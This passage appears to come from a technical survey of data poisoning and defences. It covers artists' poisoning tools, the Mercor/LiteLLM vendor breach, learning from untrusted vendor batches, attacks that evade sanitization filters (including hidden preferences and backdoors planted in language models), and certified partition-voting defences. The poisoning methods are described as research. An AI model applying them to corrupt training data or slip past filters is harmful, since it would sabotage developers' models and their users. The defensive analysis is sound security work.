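Their descriptions of what the tool can do sound more aggressive. Ben Zhao, who co-leads the lab, told an audience that enough poison causes "model implosion", in which even untargeted concepts degrade. In the Nightshade tests by Shan and colleagues, this took 100 poisoned pictures for each of 250 concepts. If they added those 25,000 pictures to the usual 100,000 clean ones, 20% of the new data was poisoned, a far larger share than artists are likely to reach in a web-scale dataset. OpenAI calls the practice "abuse", which treats it as an attack whatever its purpose.

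The same treated pictures can damage a model or keep artists' work out of training, so one corruption model covers both aims. If a developer detects treated pictures and discards them, the attempt to damage the model fails, but the artists have kept their work out of training. Shan and colleagues make this point when they describe detected poison as a "do-not-train" filter. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* nevertheless advises artists not to announce which pictures they have treated, because developers would filter them out. Keeping quiet raises developers' costs by forcing them to check every picture, and it also gives the poison a better chance of reaching a model. If a developer can cheaply remove the changes and train on the cleaned pictures, as LightShed is designed to allow, the artists achieve neither aim.

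## Compromised data vendors and learning from untrusted batches

Someone who breaks into a data vendor's systems may control everything that vendor delivers, whereas an artist controls only their own pictures. The intruder can rewrite thousands of examples according to one plan. A platform can check a dishonest crowdworker's answers against those of other workers, but an intruder may be able to change the other workers' answers too, along with the records of who gave them.

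Suppose 20 vendors each supply 5% of a developer's pictures, and an intruder fills one vendor's delivery with wolves labelled "dog". If wolves make up 2% of the honest pictures, the pooled data contain 5% mislabelled wolves and only 1.9% correctly labelled ones, so the learner calls every wolf a dog. A developer who knows which vendor sent each picture would see that one delivery contains nothing but wolves. The model of untrusted batches uses this information, and defines the corruption rate η as the fraction of sources, rather than examples, that are corrupted.

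### The Mercor breach

The best-documented break-in at a data vendor happened in March 2026 at Mercor, the company that hired the writer described earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services. The code collected login credentials from computers that ran it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that TeamPCP got into LiteLLM by compromising Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for about 40 minutes.

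Another group, Lapsus$, claims to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets.

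It is less clear how much the thieves learned about Mercor's customers. Nolan says reports that customers' datasets leaked are unconfirmed. The Next Web, drawing on a *Wired* article, says the breach may have exposed how AI companies select data, what instructions they give labellers and how they train their models. A company spokesman confirmed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, according to a news article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

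This kind of information would help someone poison a later delivery. Labelling instructions show what reviewers accept, and would be just as useful for attacking another vendor that works for the same customer. Identity documents could help an attacker pose as an approved contractor. An attacker with a copy of the honest data would be adaptive, at least towards that part of the training set.

Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports that anyone altered training data. Both describe theft, which requires only read access. However, the malicious code also collected passwords for databases and cloud accounts, which often give write access too. The breach is good evidence that an outsider can reach a major vendor's systems, but it is not a known case of poisoning. To rule out tampering, a customer would need a record of changes that the intruder could not edit.

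### Sources instead of examples

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) uses mobile phones, rather than data vendors, as its motivating example. A keyboard developer wants to learn from millions of users' typing how often each word follows another. One person types too little to reveal this, people's habits differ, and a few may send false data to embarrass the company.

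In their model, each source supplies a batch of k samples. At least a fraction 1 − η of the sources are honest, and each honest source draws its samples independently from a distribution within a distance τ of the target. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. The other sources may send anything, and may see all the honest batches first. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of the order

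τ + η/√k.

Qiao and Valiant proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. The table gives the formula's value when a tenth of the sources are corrupt.

| Samples per source | Honest sources identical (τ = 0) | Honest sources up to 0.05 from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

With one sample per source, counting corrupt sources is the same as counting corrupt examples, and the error is of order η. With 10,000 samples per source, the attacker's contribution to the error is 100 times smaller, even though the attacker still controls a tenth of the data.

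### Why grouping helps

Suppose the developer wants to know what share of users prefer detailed replies to brief ones, and the true share is 50%. If each source casts one vote, and the corrupt 10% of sources all vote for detail, the measured share rises to 55%. The corrupt votes look the same as honest votes for detail, so collecting more votes this way doesn't help.

Now suppose each source sends 10,000 votes. By chance, the share in an honest batch varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

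√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.5 percentage points.

Almost every honest batch falls between 48.5% and 51.5%, so a batch with 100% for detail stands out. If the developer takes the median of the batches, the corrupt ones have no more effect by being extreme. They shift the median most when they all lie on the same side. The median is then the point below which 55.6% of the honest batches fall, which is only 0.14 standard deviations above their centre. The attacker has moved the estimate by 0.07 percentage points instead of five.

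No other method could reliably do better in this example. Suppose the true share is either 50% or 50.14%. Honest batches would have almost the same spread in both cases, and an attacker who controls a tenth of the batches can just hide the difference. If the attacker adds batches with slightly high shares in the first case and slightly low shares in the second, the complete data look identical. The safest estimate is then halfway between the two, which is wrong by 0.07 percentage points in either case. As the batch size k grows, the spread of honest batches shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and so does the error an attacker can cause without being detected.

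This advantage disappears quickly when honest sources disagree. At η = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the two terms of the formula are equal when each source supplies four samples. In larger batches, the differences among honest sources add more to the total than the attacker does. Going from 10,000 samples per source to a million would reduce the total only from 0.051 to 0.0501.

The guarantee has to include all of τ because honest sources may all be biased in the same direction. If every honest vendor gave its workers the same slightly misleading instructions, all their batches might centre on 55% when the truth was 50%. The same batches could also appear if the truth were 60% and the instructions misled workers in the other direction. If the vendors' biases cancel out, the average will be more accurate than the formula suggests, but the buyer can't tell that from the batches alone.

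### Computing the answer

The method that Qiao and Valiant used to prove their result estimates the probability of every possible set of outcomes and then finds a distribution that fits all the estimates. For yes-or-no votes this is easy, but a list of 50 words has about 10¹⁵ subsets. Their proof also requires η to be below 1/900, although they say that this can be relaxed slightly. The sufficient number of sources, up to a constant factor, is

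(v + k + ln(1/δ)) / η²,

where v is the number of possible outcomes and δ is the probability of failure. For 1,000 words, 10,000 samples per source and a corruption rate of 0.1%, this is about 11 billion sources.

Their other algorithm applies only when all honest sources have the same distribution. If an honest source's samples are independent, the probability of any sequence of k words is the product of its words' probabilities. The algorithm tabulates how often each sequence occurs, then looks for the closest table with this product form. Its running time grows as (vk) to a power proportional to k, so it is practical only for small batches.

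Qiao and Valiant left open whether an algorithm could reach the same error in time polynomial in all of these quantities. Most of the remaining progress came in 2019, when Sitan Chen, Jerry Li and Ankur Moitra found polynomial-time algorithms whose error approaches the optimum, and Ayush Jain and Alon Orlitsky found one that nearly reaches it with close to the minimum number of sources. Faster algorithms don't remove the τ in the formula, because that limit holds for every algorithm.

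### Learning a rule from several vendors

Most buyers want to train a model rather than estimate word frequencies. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended the idea to classification, regression and other tasks. They assume that every honest source draws from the same distribution, that fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, and that on a large enough sample every rule's measured error is close to its true error. With N sources of k examples each, the slack is then at most of the order

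1/√((1 − η)Nk) + η/√k,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data. The second is the price of not knowing which sources are honest. Both shrink towards zero as the deliveries grow, which is impossible when an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of individual examples.

Their method compares the deliveries with one another before training:

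1. For each pair of vendors, it finds the rule whose error rate differs most between the two deliveries. That difference is the distance between them.
2. It keeps a vendor if at least half of the others are within a set distance.
3. It trains on all the data from the vendors it kept.

Honest vendors' deliveries are close together because they come from the same distribution. A corrupt delivery that is close to half of the others must be close to at least one honest delivery, so including it can't change any rule's measured error by much.

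In the earlier example, the perfect rule makes no mistakes on the 19 honest deliveries and disagrees with every label in the delivery of mislabelled wolves, so the method rejects that delivery. The intruder could try to avoid rejection by sending the normal mixture of animals and mislabelling only the 2% that are wolves. With 10,000 pictures per vendor and 1,000 candidate rules, honest deliveries may differ by about two percentage points on some rule by chance, so the method might accept the corrupt delivery. But that delivery would contain only a twentieth of the wolves, and the correct labels from the other 19 vendors would outnumber the wrong ones.

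The constants in the bound are large. With 20 vendors, two of them corrupt, a class of 1,000 rules and a 5% chance of failure, the full bound on the slack is about 13.5% at 10,000 examples per vendor. It falls to 1.4% at a million examples and to 0.14% at 100 million. The buyer doesn't need to know how many vendors are corrupt, and the method loses little if none are.

Keeping the vendors separate is essential. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if a learner pools the deliveries and then applies any single-dataset method, however robust, there are distributions on which an attacker has more than a 5% chance of causing an error above

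η / (8(1 − η)).

At a corruption rate of 10%, this is 1.4%, and it doesn't shrink no matter how much data each vendor sends. A developer who shuffles all purchased data into one file and discards the vendors' names loses the better guarantee.

Adding vendors cannot replace larger deliveries if the share of corrupt vendors, η, stays the same. On some distributions, the attacker has more than a 5% chance of causing an error above η/(8k), even with unlimited vendors. If only one vendor is corrupt, however, each additional honest vendor lowers η.

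### Which vendors the attacker gets

Konstantinov and colleagues consider two attackers. The weaker one controls a fixed set of sources, as hackers would after breaking into certain companies. The stronger one inspects every delivery before choosing which to replace, so it can also remove the most useful honest deliveries. Against the stronger attacker, the second term of the bound becomes η^(1/4)/√k, which at η = 0.1 is more than five times as large as against the weaker one. They suspect that this increase comes from their method of proof and that the true term is smaller.

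The LiteLLM attack fits the weaker attacker, because it reached whichever companies happened to install the malicious versions. An attacker who picks a vendor for its reputation or subject also fits, as long as the choice doesn't depend on what the vendors have delivered. The stronger attacker would need to see all the deliveries, so it is more likely to be someone inside the buyer's systems. In other corruption models, subsampling removes the advantage an attacker gets from seeing the data, but it requires discarding most of the vendors, which isn't practical for a buyer with only 20.

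Stolen labelling instructions would not weaken the guarantee, which already allows for attackers who know the honest data and the learning algorithm.

### Vendors who honestly differ

The assumption that all honest vendors draw from the same distribution is the hardest to satisfy. A vendor that employs doctors and one that employs lawyers send very different data, and the method might reject an honest specialist because nobody else covers its subject. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result that when vendors agree on the right answers but cover different inputs, a learner can find a reliable rule for each vendor's inputs, but not one shared rule that works for all of them. They also cite a proof that, when vendors differ, an attacker can increase the probability of any chosen bad outcome by an amount at least proportional to the share of vendors it controls.

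A buyer can reduce these differences by giving several vendors the same mix of tasks and the same instructions. Comparing their work one subject at a time also helps, because two sets of medical answers have more in common than medical answers and contracts do.

If the buyer has some data it trusts, it can compare each vendor with that instead. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the distance dᵢ between each delivery and a small trusted set, using the same definition of distance as above. They then choose a weight wᵢ for each source by minimising

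Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/kᵢ),

where the weights add up to one and kᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. A large λ amounts to training on everything, and a λ near zero puts all the weight on the closest source. The buyer sets λ by testing on the trusted data.

One experiment tested the weighted method on classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. Each product in turn supplied 100 trusted reviews, and every other product was an untrusted source. Nobody had tampered with the reviews, but the sources still differed because people describe books and USB drives differently. The weighted method had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the data pooled.

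To test deliberate corruption, they used animal photographs divided into 60 groups of 500. One group was trusted, and they corrupted up to 59 others in one of six ways, such as blurring the pictures, shuffling the labels or giving every picture the same label. They repeated this for 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals, which made 510 combinations of question and corruption. With 50 of the 59 untrusted sources corrupt, the weighted method did significantly better than pooling in 468 combinations and than the trusted group alone in 442. It was never significantly worse than either. Methods based on medians did reasonably well until about half of the sources were corrupt and then failed.

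These experiments used linear classifiers, and the corruption resembled faulty equipment more than sabotage. Blurred pictures make a source obviously different from the trusted set. An intruder who changes only the answers about flood insurance may keep the source's overall distance from the trusted set small, and a trusted set of 500 examples would include only a few questions on that subject. Similarly, a few hundred documents carrying a backdoor would barely change a large delivery's distance from the trusted set.

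### How many vendors real buyers have

Silva reviewed public records for the Dutch research organisation SOMO in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Amazon appears to use 18 companies for human data work, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. By these counts, one corrupt vendor would be 5.6% to 6.7% of a buyer's sources. The true vendor counts may be higher, since the mapping is probably incomplete, and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used.

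These rates are far above the 1/900 limit in Qiao and Valiant's proof. With even one corrupt vendor, getting below that limit would require more than 900 vendors. But comparing 18 vendors can still work well for a simple quantity. In the earlier example of votes for detailed replies, one corrupt vendor among 18 could move the median by about 0.04 percentage points, which is less than its typical chance variation of about 0.15 points.

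The number of vendors for each subject matters more than the total, because a buyer may use only one or two for medicine or law.

| Vendors in the subject | η if one is corrupt | What the buyer can do without trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nothing, because there is no honest delivery to compare |
| 2 | 50% | Notice that they disagree, but not tell which is right |
| 3 | 33% | Keep the two that agree, if honest deliveries are large and similar |
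| 15 | 6.7% | Compare each vendor with the majority |
| 18 | 5.6% | Compare each vendor with the majority |

Adding a third vendor makes a large difference. With a million examples from each of three vendors, one of them corrupt, and the same 1,000 rules, Konstantinov and colleagues' bound gives a slack of about 4.2%. If the buyer pooled the three deliveries, the limit for deterministic rules would be η/(1 − η), or 50%.

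A buyer may also have fewer independent sources than vendors. The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of companies at once, so one intruder could compromise several vendors. Some freelancers may also work for more than one vendor. A buyer should group together data that an attacker could take over all at once. Grouping by worker helps against a dishonest worker but not against an intruder who can edit every worker's answers. Three vendors that store their data with the same compromised contractor count as one source.

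The theorems also assume that every vendor supplies the same amount of data, whereas a real buyer may get half of its data from one company. The method still gives that company the same weight as any other when it compares vendors, but rejecting it would remove half of the buyer's data.

### When most of the sources are corrupt

As with crowdworkers, once half of the sources are corrupt, it is impossible to tell from their data alone which ones are honest. In 2017, Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant studied two ways to get something useful even then, and Qiao and Valiant summarise both.

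In list-decodable learning, which dates back to 2008, the learner returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. If a fraction η of the sources is corrupt, the list needs about 1/(1 − η) answers. For example, if three quarters of the sources are corrupt, they can form three groups as large as the honest one, each consistent with its own false version of the facts, so the learner must return about four answers.

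A buyer with four contradictory models has to choose one, but this takes little expert work. Suppose the accurate model is right on 90% of the questions where it disagrees with any other model. An expert who compares it with another model on five of those questions, and keeps whichever was right more often, will reject the accurate one less than 1% of the time. Three such comparisons reduce four models to one, so 15 expert answers give about a 97% chance of keeping the accurate model. The buyer doesn't have to guess which subject the attacker chose, because the models' disagreements show which one it was. However, if a false model differs only when a trigger is present, ordinary questions won't reveal the difference.

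In the semi-verified model, the learner has a small set of verified data from the start and returns a single answer. The buyer pays for verification in advance and avoids training several models. The verified set can be too small to train on by itself, since it mainly serves to show which part of the untrusted data to believe. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that the 2017 work treats the untrusted data as one dataset and requires convex objectives, which rules out training large neural networks. Their weighting method also uses a trusted set, but it makes use of the division into sources.

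Qiao and Valiant suggested that their product-form tables might extend to a corrupt majority if the learner looked for a mixture of about 1/(1 − η) tables instead of one. They left the algorithm and its analysis to future work.

Neither approach protects a buyer whose only supplier in a subject is corrupt. As η approaches one, the list grows without limit, and the delivery has no honest part that verified data could help identify. When Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted all 59 untrusted sources, their method did no better than training on the trusted group alone. Such a buyer has to verify enough data to train on or find two more suppliers.

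## Choosing how strong an attacker to defend against

A buyer who gets medical data from a single supplier can assume either that an intruder controls the whole delivery, which no defence can withstand without trusted data, or that the supplier's security holds and no defence is needed. Most developers need an assumption between these two, and researchers disagree about where to set it. Some argue that a defence must withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Others argue that published attacks assume access that no real attacker has, so defending against them reduces accuracy and wastes effort.

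### Attackers who know the filter

Many developers delete unusual-looking examples before training, a practice called data sanitization. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters on linear classifiers. Some filters measured how far an example lay from its class average or its nearest neighbours, and another measured how badly a trained model fitted it. Each filter deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. The simulated attacker could add examples amounting to 3% of the clean data.

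Even with the filters in place, the attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacker placed poisoned examples close together so that they had near neighbours and looked normal to some filters. Other filters depend on class averages, which a small group of examples can hardly move, so the attacker searched only among examples that those filters would accept. Older attacks designed without filters in mind failed. Even an improved version of an earlier attack that accounted for some filters reached only 10% error on the spam data when a different filter removed the examples that the model fitted badly.

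The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues concede that a real attacker might not know all this, but argue that a defender should be safe even from one who does. Even with that knowledge, the attack barely changed the error rate on pictures of the digits 1 and 7, because two of the filters provably limit the damage on that dataset when the attacker's budget is small.

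Language models have the same problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made instruction data from short, ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. A language-model filter given a full description of the attack and its target flagged at most 5.8% of this poison, although filters of the same type caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset. After training on the remaining data, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of tests, compared with 80% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate to 60%. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate from 78% to 24%.

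These results are more relevant to an attacker who supplies most or all of a dataset, such as a compromised sole vendor, than to a stranger who plants a few hundred web comments. In the main tests, every example was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000.

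Filters stop some poison that was not designed to evade them. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rejected all of the poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025), which was not written to pass as normal. But such poison can also get past a filter by chance. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the attack taught a model to refuse certain requests, and refusals are easy to learn. A filter that discarded the half of the training data that the model fitted worst removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have.

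*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a similar history for attacks on a model's inputs rather than its training data. Ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs all failed once attackers optimised against them, and seven of nine defences accepted at one conference relied on a flaw that tailored attacks could get around. Newer filters may be better but face the same difficulty. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter that doesn't need to know the corruption rate, acknowledges that adaptive attacks shrink the differences that detectors look for.

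### Attacks that weaken outside their original tests

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated four well-known attacks on image classifiers and changed the test conditions one at a time. All four attacks make small changes to training pictures so that the network later misclassifies one chosen picture, or any picture with a trigger. A more common training method, combined with routine flipping and cropping, cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. When the network was tested on a mirror image of the picture the attacker had chosen, the first of these two attacks succeeded only 7% of the time.

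They then ran these attacks and two newer ones under standard conditions on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned. The middle columns of the table are for networks pretrained on other images. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Attack | Success in original set-up | Attacker knows the network | Attacker doesn't know the network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
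| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones are a cause for concern. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) replies that attacks still succeed in many settings and that stronger ones may follow. The fragile attacks also had to keep every label correct and every picture almost unchanged, constraints that many real attackers don't face. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models of four sizes were not tuned to any particular model.

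*Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), argues that earlier papers on federated learning assumed attackers who control too many devices. In federated learning, phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. The earlier papers assumed that an attacker controlled 20–50% of the devices, but for a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic limit at 0.1% for an attacker who corrupts the data on devices, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and rewrites the updates.

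The argument is mainly about cost. If a cheap phone costs $25, controlling 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million and controlling 25% would cost $6.25 billion, before paying the engineers. Those engineers could probably earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. But an attacker could instead compromise a popular app or software component, as Shejwalkar and colleagues also mention. The attack on LiteLLM reached thousands of companies that way.

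With attackers held to realistic limits, even a server that simply averaged all the updates produced a working model. On a handwriting dataset, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when the attacker corrupted data and to 73.4% when the attacker rewrote updates. The researchers call this highly robust, although many companies would consider a ten-point loss serious. The case for defences that need little computation is stronger. With rules that limit the influence of unusual updates, attackers who controlled 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. A cap on how much data each device could contribute also worked well against corrupted data.

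These findings cover only attempts to lower overall accuracy, not backdoors. They also assume the company already blocks fake accounts. If one person can register a million of them, the 0.1% limit no longer holds.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. Many of those methods need gradients, calculations that show which small change would most affect a model's output. The researchers found no case of criminals using these methods in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few that the researchers examined closely relied on decades-old tricks.

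The sample includes only pages the detector was unsure about, so it misses any that fooled the detector completely. The evidence also concerns attackers who evade a finished model, not ones who poison its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their criticism of research habits is better supported. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as "real-world" and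 notes that academics staged some of them, and that there is no obvious criminal who would want to repeat those.

The dispute continues. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, and says most defences against such attacks require a lot of resources for little benefit.

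Treating the attacker's knowledge and control as separate assumptions resolves much of the disagreement. The attacker that Koh and colleagues simulated knew almost everything but could add only 3% to the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed attackers far less control, but still assumed the attackers knew how the server combined updates. Details of a defence can leak or appear in a paper, and the developer can't make them secret again. Attackers need resources for each account, device or page they control, and the developer can increase the amount they need. It is therefore reasonable to assume a well-informed attacker with limited resources.

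### Certificates from a vote

A certificate holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain a certificate for neural networks using the same kind of split and vote as Hanneke and colleagues. A fixed formula turns each training example's content into a number that determines which of k parts the example joins. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on the answer, with the most common one chosen.

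An inserted example joins only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. The worst it can do is move that vote from the winner to the runner-up, which takes one vote from the winner and gives one to its rival. The gap between them shrinks by two. If "dog" beats "not a dog" by 700 votes to 300, the gap is 400, and it takes at least 200 insertions to close it. In general, the answer can't change as long as the number of insertions is at most

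(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the gap if a tie would go to the runner-up. Deleting an example also affects one part. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part and the new version may join another. The attacker gains nothing from knowing the formula, since no example can join two parts.

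To withstand 250 insertions, the developer needs a gap of 500 votes between the winner and the runner-up, or 501 if ties favour the runner-up. That takes at least 500 models, each trained on no more than about 0.2% of the data, and with only 500 they must all agree. If 80% of the models vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the gap is 60% of the votes, so the developer needs 834 models, each trained on 0.12% of the data.

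Souly and colleagues poisoned a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. One five-hundredth of its training text is 520 million tokens, enough to train a 26-million-parameter model at the same ratio. Five hundred such models would have the same total number of parameters as the original, but each would be far weaker, and weak models are less likely to agree.

### What the certificates cost in accuracy

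Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. They also tested a version for attackers who can change only labels. That version divides only the labels into parts, and every model can learn general features from all of the pictures.

The certificate in the table is the number of changes at which half of the test pictures are still both correctly classified and certified. Accuracy is measured on data with no attack.

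| Dataset | Models | Accuracy, any insertion or deletion | Certificate, any insertion or deletion | Accuracy, label flips only | Certificate, label flips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |
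| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |

Digits are so easy to classify that 50 pictures per model are enough for a useful vote. On the photographs, adding models makes the certificate worse, because the individual models become too inaccurate to produce a large gap in the vote. With 1,000 models, the average model is right 23% of the time, and the vote classifies fewer than half of the test pictures correctly even without an attack.

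When it is justified to assume that the attacker cannot change the pictures, the label-only version gives much better results. On the photographs, it raises the best certificate from 9 to 392, and accuracy at those settings from 70% to 89%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in federated learning. Two certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for simple averaging. Limiting the size of each update did not reduce accuracy, but it provided no certificate.

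Later methods use the data more efficiently. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists several, including bagging, which trains each model on a random subset and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Finite Aggregation improves the certificates by dividing the data more finely and reusing each piece in several models in a structured way. The paper also notes that voting protects against backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

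If a model needs n examples to be useful and the dataset has N, a developer using partition voting can train about N/n models and certify robustness to at most half that many inserted examples. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from more data or from models that learn from fewer examples.

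### Setting a budget

The six questions about access identify the kind of attacker, but the developer still has to decide how many examples that attacker has the resources to corrupt. Suppose a navigation company trains a traffic-sign recogniser on 39,000 pictures. Drivers upload the pictures from dashboard cameras, and paid staff label them. A haulage firm wants the app to misread signs that ban lorries. Assume voting works as well here as it did on the German signs.

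1. Estimate what the attacker can afford. The company accepts one training picture per registered camera, and registering a camera costs $125. If the attack is worth about $1,000 to the firm, it can afford 8 pictures. The estimate should use the cheapest route available, including stolen accounts. For planted web text, the cost depends on how many attempts it takes to get one document through the filters.

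2. Add a margin. The firm may value the attack more than the company thinks, or may find a discount. A margin of 2.5 times gives a budget of 20 pictures. No theorem supplies this number, so the company should publish it along with the estimate behind it.

3. Separate the assumptions that the company can enforce from those it only hopes are true. It can enforce the limit of one picture per camera, and it can assign labelling tasks at random. It can only hope that the firm doesn't know how the recogniser works or won't cooperate with other firms. A guarantee should rest on the enforced assumptions alone.

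4. Report the budget at which the defence fails. With 50 models, accuracy is 89.2% without an attack, and at 20 inserted pictures about half of the signs are still correctly read and certified. No sign can have a certificate above 25, because the gap can't exceed 50 votes. For a defence without a proof, the company would have to strengthen an attack designed against that defence until it succeeded, and report the budget it took.

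5. Repeat the estimate when costs fall. If the price of registering a camera drops to $25, the firm can afford 40 pictures, and the same margin gives 100. That is four times the highest possible certificate, although nothing about the recogniser has changed.

Filters that stop only poorly informed attackers can still be useful. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that such attackers are more common in practice. But a filter that compares each picture with the rest of the dataset can undermine the certificate, because one inserted picture might change which pictures the filter deletes from many parts of the dataset. A filter that checks each picture separately avoids this problem.

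### The same system with the wrong attacker

Suppose the company forgets that drivers supply the pictures and assumes that only its labelling staff could cheat. It uses the label-only version with 400 models, which in Levine and Feizi's tests had 95.8% accuracy and a certificate of 176 flips. Both figures are higher than 89.2% and 20, but the certificate does not hold for this system. All 400 models share features learned from all of the pictures, so one uploaded picture could in principle affect every vote, and the company has no proven protection against the haulage firm.

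Suppose the company assumes that the attacker can add a fifth as many pictures as the drivers do, in line with the lower end of the range in the federated-learning papers. That is about 7,800 pictures, so a certificate would require a gap of about 15,600 votes. The company would have to train at least that many models to recognise 43 kinds of sign from two or three pictures each. Even if it assumed 1%, it would need about 780 models with 50 pictures each, and accuracy had already fallen to 55.9% with 100 models. The theorem would still be true, but hardly any sign would receive a certificate.

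The company could also change the system to fit the milder assumption. If it took all of the pictures with its own survey cars and kept outsiders from altering them, an attacker could change only the labels, and the certificate of 176 flips would apply. The company would then have to ensure that no labeller, or group of labellers working together, handled more than 176 of the 39,000 pictures, which would take at least 222 independent labellers. Whether this is better than losing 6.6 points of accuracy depends on how much the survey cars and labelling cost, which the company can find out more easily than the haulage firm's intentions.
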